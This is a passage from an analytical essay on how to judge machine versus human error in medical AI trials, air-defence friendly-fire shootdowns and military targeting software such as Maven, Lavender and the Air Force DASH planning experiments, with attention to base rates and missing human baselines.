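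Proxy outcomes, which stand in for the result people care about, can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Epic's billing codes made its model look better. At Penda, a proxy could make a tool look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after a visit at which raters thought they had received inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% when all the medicine was appropriate. Patients may have been happier when they got the drugs they wanted. If so, a tool that stopped needless antibiotics could appear to make more patients seek care elsewhere.

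Whether advice arrives in time to be useful depends on how the tool fits into a visit, and no set of written cases would have revealed the problems Penda had with AI Consult. Clinicians had to request feedback from an earlier version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. During development, Penda found that advice given as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory came too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan. Checking each entry as the clinician finished it solved that problem, but the program then slowed down when many people used it at once, and engineers had to rewrite parts of it.

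Users also ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In the Kenyan trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and the rest not at all, and the reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. These reviewers were reading records too, so some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't write down.

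Coaching seems to help. In the earlier Kenyan study, clinicians with AI Consult initially left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. After Penda improved the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, the rate for clinicians with the tool fell to 20%. The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect.

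But following more advice helps only if the advice is good. In Nigeria, 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have taken it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they chose only slightly better than they would have at random. Following more of the model's advice might therefore improve care in Nairobi but make little difference in Kano.

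### Two trials that succeeded

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening produced one of the strongest positive results for medical AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that method or to one in which a program first scored each scan for risk. In the second group, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, with the program's marks to help them.

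Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The false positive rate was 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, often because the last screening missed them.

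The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI method qualified as non-inferior, but the trial didn't prove that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

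MASAI avoided most of the problems that affected the other tools. The program received a standard image rather than a hurried description, and its developers had trained it on the same kind of scan. Biopsies and later diagnoses supplied the ground truth, so nobody had to judge the quality of a note. The program also changed the workflow directly by deciding which scans got a second reader, so the radiologists could concentrate on those. But the trial tested only one program, used by experienced radiologists at four screening sites in a single region of Sweden. It didn't test the program alone, and it wasn't designed to show whether fewer women die.

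A weak model can help too if it prompts the right person to act. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) tested Epic's first sepsis model on 598 patients in an American emergency department. For a randomly chosen group, the alarm appeared in the patient's record and went to a pharmacist, who could help start antibiotics. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other, and patients in the alarm group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and limited to one hospital, but it found a benefit from the same model that had scored an AUC of 0.63 elsewhere.

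## What do air defence shootdowns show about machine and human error?

Armies can't randomly assign incoming missiles to a computer or a crew, the way hospitals can randomly assign patients to care with or without a program. Most public evidence about machines and people in air defence comes from wars, and much of it from investigations of fratricide, the military term for an attack on one's own or allied forces. Investigators can often explain in detail how a particular mistake happened, but it is much harder to tell whether computers or crews make such mistakes more often. That comparison also requires knowing how many times each was right, and nobody investigates those cases.

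### Seconds to decide

Armed forces automated air defence early because parts of it happen too fast for people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide in one of the 2003 shootdowns. A crew may also have to watch many tracks at once. Each track is the computer's record of one moving object.

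When Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer compares features such as its speed, height and path with those of known kinds of target. It then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The crew and the computer also have to work out whose it is. They can use flight plans, reports from other units and IFF (identification friend or foe), radio equipment that lets an aircraft show it is friendly by answering a coded challenge. In automatic mode, the battery then fires unless someone stops it.

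An aircraft that the computer has classed as a missile is in particular danger, because nobody expects a missile to answer an IFF challenge. Even without that error, silence is weak evidence that an object is hostile. In Iraq in 2003, there were 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of the friendly flights, 410 friendly aircraft would have been silent, and about 98% of the silent objects would have been friendly.

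The US Army and Navy used their automated air defence systems differently. On a cruiser with Aegis, the Navy's system, the captain normally decides whether to fire, with advice from a roomful of specialists in the combat information center. Two people in a van ran an Army Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

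### Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In March 2003, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry later criticised the software's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq might have had.

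After that, commanders wanted a second look at targets, so they had batteries keep launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where the ballistic missile should have been, and the pilot died.

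In the 2007 review, Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The later account implies instead that the computer reported a target that didn't exist and the interceptor then hit a real aircraft by bad luck. If so, software better at recognising aircraft might not have saved the pilot.

The Defense Science Board found that the version of IFF in use had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft also couldn't reliably share their tracks or recognise when two radars were following the same object. A battery could therefore be largely isolated, sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion. The board also counted a third fratricide incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

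Hawley traces the two shootdowns to human decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and the Army didn't teach crews about it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could. The Army's inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

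### One record, several error rates

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the engagements as successes, and the Defense Science Board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success".

Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, and calls that rate unacceptable. Both verdicts are based on the same month of fighting, but the error rate depends heavily on which total the two mistakes are divided by.

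| What the two mistakes are divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Days of battery operation (60 batteries, 30 days) | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Coalition sorties (flights by one aircraft) | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sorties multiplied by batteries | Up to 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

The figure in the last row is calculated as if every battery observed every sortie once. This overstates how many sorties each battery could see, but a battery may also have classified the same aircraft several times. The board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

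Each rate is useful for a different purpose. An engineer improving the classification software needs the error rate per observation. A pilot would care about the risk per sortie, and someone who flew 30 sorties would have faced a total risk of about 1 in 700. A commander who has just learned that a Patriot has fired needs the rate per engagement, because only that rate shows how likely the target was to be friendly. The per-observation rate of one in a million would mislead that commander, just as the per-engagement rate of 18% would mislead a pilot about the risk of each flight.

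These rates are also imprecise because there were so few events. If the 11 engagements were independent, the 95% interval for the share that hit friendly aircraft would run from 2% to 52%. Even a system that stopped only 72% of missiles would have a 5% chance of stopping nine out of nine, as Patriot did. The missiles were fairly slow and didn't break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991. The board still considered them somewhat difficult targets, partly because Patriot had to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

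The low base rate of enemy missiles explains much of the 18%. Patriot's automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. With 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties, Patriot would have hit 0.2 friendly aircraft on average, or about one for every 4,500 missiles, if it had engaged every missile and made mistakes at the same rate per sortie. But a real attack on that scale would fill the sky with debris and interference, which could make mistakes more common.

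Patriot would have needed a very low error rate to be safe in Iraq. To hit, on average, no more than one friendly aircraft in every ten campaigns of that size, it could make at most one mistake per 410,000 sorties. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 1.23 million sorties without a mistake, or 30 such campaigns.

Patriot quite plausibly saved more lives than it took. The two shootdowns killed three people, and the nine missiles could well have killed more, since a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991. But judging Patriot's automatic operation requires a comparison with crews who had more control. They might have stopped all nine missiles without hitting either aircraft, or they might have hesitated and let one through. The board favoured more operator involvement, which seems sensible when missiles arrive at a rate of nine a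 month, but it had no results from crews working that way to compare.

Hawley thinks the Air Force effectively took Patriot out of the fight when it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without permission, because there is often no time to ask for it. There were no more ballistic missiles to stop during the rest of the war, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### The right data, misread

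The most notorious human error in air defence happened on July 3, 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. But Navy investigators found from the data Aegis had recorded that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. An operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft near the airport the airliner had just left.

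Aegis had therefore supplied largely correct data that frightened people misread, whereas in Iraq people acted on false information from the computers. Advocates of more automation can fairly point out that the recorded climb and the civilian code were good reasons not to fire, and that software could have acted on them.

But human and machine error are hard to separate here. The Aegis displays showed altitude as a number but didn't directly indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings during a battle. A better display might have prevented the mistake without giving the computer any more authority. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was also following the aircraft and decided that it wasn't a threat. One captain's error, however terrible, is poor evidence of how well captains judge in general.

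Specialists in human error had widely discussed the Vincennes case by the time of the Iraq war, but Hawley found no mention of it in 20 years of the Army's assessments of how people worked with Patriot.

### Rescoring the Gulf War

Much of the Army's trust in Patriot dated from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Hawley writes that the Army came out of that war believing crews should react quickly and trust the system without question, and that it then gave them less training and put less experienced people in the job. But the evidence for that trust became much weaker as people outside the Army examined Patriot's record.

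The early figures in the table come from *Theodore Postol*, an encyclopedia article about an MIT physicist who became Patriot's best-known critic. The later ones come from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, and from Lewis and Postol's *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993).

| Who gave the figure | Patriot's record against Scuds |
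|---|---|
| President George H. W. Bush, February 1991 | 41 of 42 intercepted (98%) |
| US Army, first estimate | 80% success in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel |
| US Army, revised estimate | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence of success in about 9% of cases, weaker evidence in another 16% |
| Lewis and Postol, 1993 | No unambiguous evidence of even one destroyed warhead |

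These people were partly counting different things. "Intercepted" can mean that a Patriot reached a Scud, broke it up, knocked it off course or destroyed its warhead. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) describes one supposed success over Riyadh in which the Patriot hit the Scud, which broke into large pieces. One piece struck an office building, killing one person and injuring scores.

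The Army also collected little performance data during the fighting, and GAO found that without it nobody could say precisely how well Patriot had done. GAO counted Scud wreckage with embedded Patriot fragments as strong evidence, and radar data showing that a Patriot had come close as weaker evidence. GAO had already told Congress in April 1992 that two of the main documents behind the Army project manager's claim of 70% success didn't support it.

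Wreckage could also be misleading evidence of a kill, because Scuds often broke up by themselves on the way down, and some that no Patriot had engaged turned out to have dud or partly burned warheads. If a Patriot had been fired at one of those, investigators could have taken the same wreckage as proof of a kill. Some of the warheads the Army counted as destroyed had come down in the desert or the sea, where there was nothing to damage. The Army needed to compare engaged Scuds with unengaged ones, just as a drug trial needs patients who don't get the drug. The small scoring team also included officials from the office in charge of Patriot, who had an interest in the result.

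The Army sometimes got the cause of damage wrong. On January 25, 1991, three Patriots fell back onto Tel Aviv and exploded, two of them in residential areas. An Israeli newspaper reported one death, 44 injuries and damage to thousands of apartments. Slate reports that the Army blamed Scuds that the Patriots had missed, but an ABC cameraman had filmed the incident and an Israeli defence spokesman acknowledged that Patriots were responsible. Counting only the Scuds hit that night would leave out the harm the Patriots themselves caused.

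The 9% figure is the share of cases with strong evidence that Patriot succeeded. Its actual success rate could have been higher, because Patriots could have destroyed other Scuds without leaving such evidence. Postol relied heavily on 140 videos made by television crews, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). News cameras recorded only some of the engagements. Their videos may also miss the moment of contact, because at 30 frames a second, two missiles closing at 3 kilometres a second get 100 metres nearer to each other between frames. A video that shows a warhead exploding on the ground is better evidence, because that warhead clearly survived.

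In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, defenders of Patriot, including employees of its maker, Raytheon, objected that Lewis and Postol had defined success in a way that virtually guaranteed a finding of total failure. The objection has some merit, since knocking a Scud away from a city may be a success even if its warhead survives. But accepting it wouldn't reconcile the video with the Army's figures. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed both sets of evidence and found an "absolute contradiction" between them. The true success rate is still unknown, but the public evidence suggests it was low, and there is no good reason to believe a figure near 98%.

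GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the fatal miss at Dhahran to a software fault that made tracking less accurate the longer a battery ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact binary form, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, it was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery looked for it in the wrong place. The computer never showed the crew the target, so their judgment could not have made up for the fault. Two weeks before the miss, the Army had received Israeli data showing that accuracy fell during long runs.

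The claims about 2003 are much more credible, because data from other sensors confirmed the results of those engagements. But by then the Army had spent 12 years training crews to trust a system based on a record that the Army's own data couldn't support.

### The Red Sea, 2024

After the shootdowns in Iraq, the Army tested a new command post meant to give people in Patriot battalions a better picture of the air battle before they fired. Hawley compares it to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, had such a center when it shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on the night of December 21–22, 2024.

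The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. It fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

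The crew of the Gettysburg mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system listed the jets as "unknown". The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead also had problems.

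Investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, concluding that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and "neither responsible nor prudent". Others also had chances to intervene. Air Force Times reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, which left little time to practise together.

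The official accounts of this accident support different classifications. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion in the group. An analyst working from that summary would record a purely human error. But according to TWZ, Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. In the fuller account, a captain made a bad decision using a picture produced partly by faulty machines.

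The Gettysburg case weakens the idea that more human control would have been enough to fix Patriot, because a captain and a full team made the decision and still fired on their own aircraft. It doesn't show that the computer should have decided instead, since software relying on the same IFF and network would have lacked the same information.

### Three jets over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). All six crew members ejected safely. Many people assumed that a ground-based missile battery had fired, which would have made the incident resemble the friendly fire shootdowns of the Iraq war.

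The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the first official accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es. TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, thought the damage to one jet fitted that explanation but couldn't confirm it. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, wrote that Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid had caused the confusion, but Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted that the report about the Kuwaiti jet was still uncorroborated.

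Official accounts haven't settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists three jets lost to friendly fire over Kuwait but doesn't identify who fired. An analyst counting machine errors in early March might have recorded three. If the newspaper's sources are right, there were no machine errors, and a pilot made either three separate errors or the same error three times.

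In another case, on December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The investigation is still under way, and it isn't clear whether anything hit the F-16, or whether the mistake began with a person or a sensor.

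### What accident reports leave out

In another case, in 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after mistaking them for Iraqi gunships, even though the pilots had tried to identify them by eye and by IFF. All 26 people on board died, according to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*.

| Case | Information from the machines | Human decision | Deaths |
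|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Largely correct | Crew misread it and captain fired | 290 |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | No friendly IFF reply | Pilots misidentified helicopters and fired | 26 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classed as a missile | Crew accepted it | 2 |
| F/A-18, Iraq, 2003 | False missile track | Director readied launchers in automatic mode | 1 |
| F/A-18, Red Sea, 2024 | Jet listed as unknown, IFF faulty | Captain fired | 0 |

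Shootdowns attributed to human error killed 316 people and those attributed to Patriot's software killed 3, a ratio of about 100 to 1, mostly because one of the aircraft was an airliner. The gap is much smaller when counting shootdowns instead of deaths, and the Red Sea case could be attributed to either. Neither comparison includes the number of opportunities for error. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Red Sea shootdown, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting. Nobody has published how often their crews looked at a friendly jet and correctly held fire.

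Even complete counts wouldn't allow a fair comparison, because people and machines usually get different cases. Commanders rely on automatic fire against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond but rarely look like aircraft. They assign more of the ambiguous aircraft to people, who may then make more mistakes because their cases are harder. Machines could instead get the harder cases if crews take over only when the situation is calm enough.

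Near misses would provide more evidence, since they are more common than shootdowns, but they often go unrecorded. Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode almost caused fratricides in 1991. When a crew overrules a false alarm, there is no accident to investigate, so accident reports tend to miss the cases in which human judgment worked. They also miss the cases in which a computer correctly ignored an aircraft that a nervous crew might have shot at.

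Accident reports are much better at disproving claims that something can't happen. Before 2003, Patriot's users believed the system wouldn't misidentify an aircraft as a missile, and the shootdown of one Tornado showed they were wrong. A good investigation can also find a fault that many machines share, as the Navy's did with IFF after the Red Sea shootdown, and fixing it may prevent accidents on ships that have never had one.

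Estimating an error rate requires a record of ordinary decisions as well as disastrous ones. In peacetime, the Army could disconnect a Patriot battery's launchers, let it track friendly aircraft, and record every time the software would have fired. Crews could then judge recordings of the same tracks without seeing what the software decided. This would compare their false alarms on the same traffic, but the Army would still need target missiles or simulations to measure how many real attacks each would miss.

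A fair comparison would also require properly trained crews. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports, but the crews hadn't reached the required standard in training. The test therefore couldn't show how often the software would lead a competent crew to fire on a friendly aircraft.

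## Is there evidence that machines choose targets better than people?

An air defence crew mostly has to identify moving objects. Officers who choose targets on the ground usually have more time, but they also have to work out who is inside a house or a car. Armed forces now use software to help with this, mostly decision-support systems that search images and other intelligence for possible targets, as Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains.

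The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could choose targets better than people. He argued that a machine doesn't panic, tire or seek revenge, and that it can wait when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't need to protect itself. It can also combine more information than a person can, without distorting new facts to fit expectations. Arkin gave the Vincennes as an example of people doing this. He
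 claimed only that machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect, and he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until someone had shown that they could.

Companies and armies now make similar claims about decision-support tools. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies targeting software to the US military, called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says its data tools make intelligence analysis more precise and less prone to error, but gives no figures in its public explanation, last updated in October 2026.

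Part of Arkin's argument doesn't depend on machine judgment. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a proposal by the researcher Larry Lewis that unmanned vehicles should move closer and take longer to identify a threat, since no one dies when one is lost. But a person flying a drone from another continent can be just as patient, so an army can get this benefit while leaving the decision to a person. The rest of the argument is that machines can tell fighters from civilians at least as well as people can, and that commanders will use this ability to hold fire. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because a machine will carry out even a reckless policy steadily.

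### Faster, more accurate or less harmful

A targeting system could outperform people by working faster, identifying targets more accurately or killing fewer civilians. Most published figures are about speed.

Many claims that machines choose targets better than people concern Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and trains software to recognise people, vehicles and equipment in drone and satellite images. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the results with other intelligence and passes proposed targets up the chain of command. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared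 that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco reports that the general in charge judged the project by how efficient targeting was, and thought details of how the system was used were unsuitable for publication. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the smaller cell chose more or fewer wrong targets than the larger one.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models, including Anthropic's Claude. She also thinks that people are losing the ability to cross-check the results. If 2% of targets are wrong, that increase would raise the number of mistakes from 20 a day to 100, and the error rate would have to fall to 0.4% to keep it at 20. The increase in daily mistakes matters less if the army has a fixed list of targets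 and only works through it faster.

Speed can also spare civilians. A strike that arrives ten minutes after an analyst sees a rocket launcher is more likely to hit the launcher than one that arrives the next day, and analysts could use the time they save to check targets. But both benefits would appear as fewer errors or deaths, which someone would still have to count.

The second of the US Air Force's DASH planning experiments, held in Las Vegas in 2025, shows how easily people can mistake speed for accuracy. Teams had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said that not all of the software's plans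 would work. A tired officer could easily approve a flawed plan, such as the general's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* of one that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), credits AI with better accuracy in its title, but its text claims only that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, an algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be unusable, and checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take 100 hours. A commander needs only one good plan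 for each problem, so about 300 options per problem could still be useful if the software ranked them well. The announcement gives no results for the top-ranked plans.

### Four accuracy figures

Public figures on accuracy are much rarer. These four are the most informative, though three of them came without a sample size.

| System | Reported result | People on the same task | Sample | Who decided what was correct |
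|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's image recognition | Identified about 60% of objects | 84% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles | Right about 25% of the time with a new sensor | Not tested | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lavender | 90% of marked people affiliated with Hamas | Not reported | Several hundred marked people, chosen at random | Israeli intelligence staff |
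| Best planning tool in the third DASH experiment | 97% of plans viable | 48% | Not stated | The Air Force |

Only the Maven figures compare a machine's identifications with people's, in this case those of analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises the figures from Bloomberg's reporting. The analysts did clearly better, at 84% to Maven's 60%. But these percentages appear to be sensitivities, meaning the share of real targets each identified, and without the number of false alarms they can't establish who was better overall.

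The percentages also don't account for how many images the analysts and Maven can each search. Suppose there are 1,000 enemy vehicles in a region, and the analysts have time to check a tenth of the images. They would find about 84 vehicles, while Maven would search all the images and find 600. Maven would also produce false alarms across the whole region, and each one could lead to a strike on something harmless.

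Maven's accuracy has varied widely with the conditions. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, its first algorithm was about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Both accounts could be right, because the training images emphasised deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, mentions later trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

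Developers can correct such faults. Probasco reports that when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it. All of these results are several years old, and the field has changed quickly, so Maven may now recognise objects better than the analysts do. The public record contains no newer comparison.

Recognising an object is also only the first step in choosing a target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) describes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* how Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were friends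 on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of image recognition would count the detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but if Barakat is telling the truth, a count of civilian harm should include the two deaths.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of a missile-detection program, as described by Major General Daniel Simpson of the Air Force. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about a quarter of the time but reported 90% confidence. A commander who required 85% confidence before acting would have accepted the wrong answers along with the right ones.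 Simpson blamed the training data. No people took the test, so it can't show that analysts would have done better, although most people who know what a missile looks like from the side could probably make a decent guess from above.

### What the 90% for Lavender means

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. According to a part of the report reposted by iSideWith, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system.

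The sample came from people Lavender had already marked, so the 90% is a positive predictive value. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the number wrongly marked could be roughly 2,400 to 5,000. That number would grow if officers lowered the threshold to get more targets, because they would be adding weaker cases.

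Drawing a random sample was a sound method, but the ground truth was less reliable because the staff checked army intelligence against other army intelligence and could have missed any mistake that both contained. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing, which Lavender was meant to identify. The most important gap is the lack of a human baseline. Lavender's 10% error rate would be half that of analysts who picked the wrong person 20% of the time without it, but double that of analysts who were wrong 5% of the time.

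The IDF rejects Abraham's account. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. Its rules require an analyst to verify each target independently and an authorised officer to approve it. If the IDF follows these rules, the 90% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the strikes, and the claim to test is that analysts make fewer mistakes with the database than without it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

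Better identification might not spare many civilians. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked men marked as targets at home, at night, with their families present. Suppose 100 such strikes each kill the man and four relatives, and ten of the men are not fighters. The strikes kill 410 civilians. If perfect identification led the army to attack ten real fighters at home instead, the total would fall only to 400. If the army cancelled those ten strikes and didn't replace them, it would fall to 360. Most of the deaths come from the decision to bomb homes, which people made and improving Lavender would not change.

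### The best result for machines

The third DASH experiment produced the most impressive figures in favour of machines. In the Air Force's account, given in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's. Tools could generate a plan in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

The human planners' 48% success rate suggests that the test was unusual, because professionals whose plans usually failed more than half the time would not keep their jobs for long. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the test, confirmed this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant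 was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of them.

The software that scored 97% relied on its developers to reformat the spreadsheets and translate the written briefing into a form it could use. The organisers also added weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Weather was the general's example of what the software had not accounted for in the second experiment.

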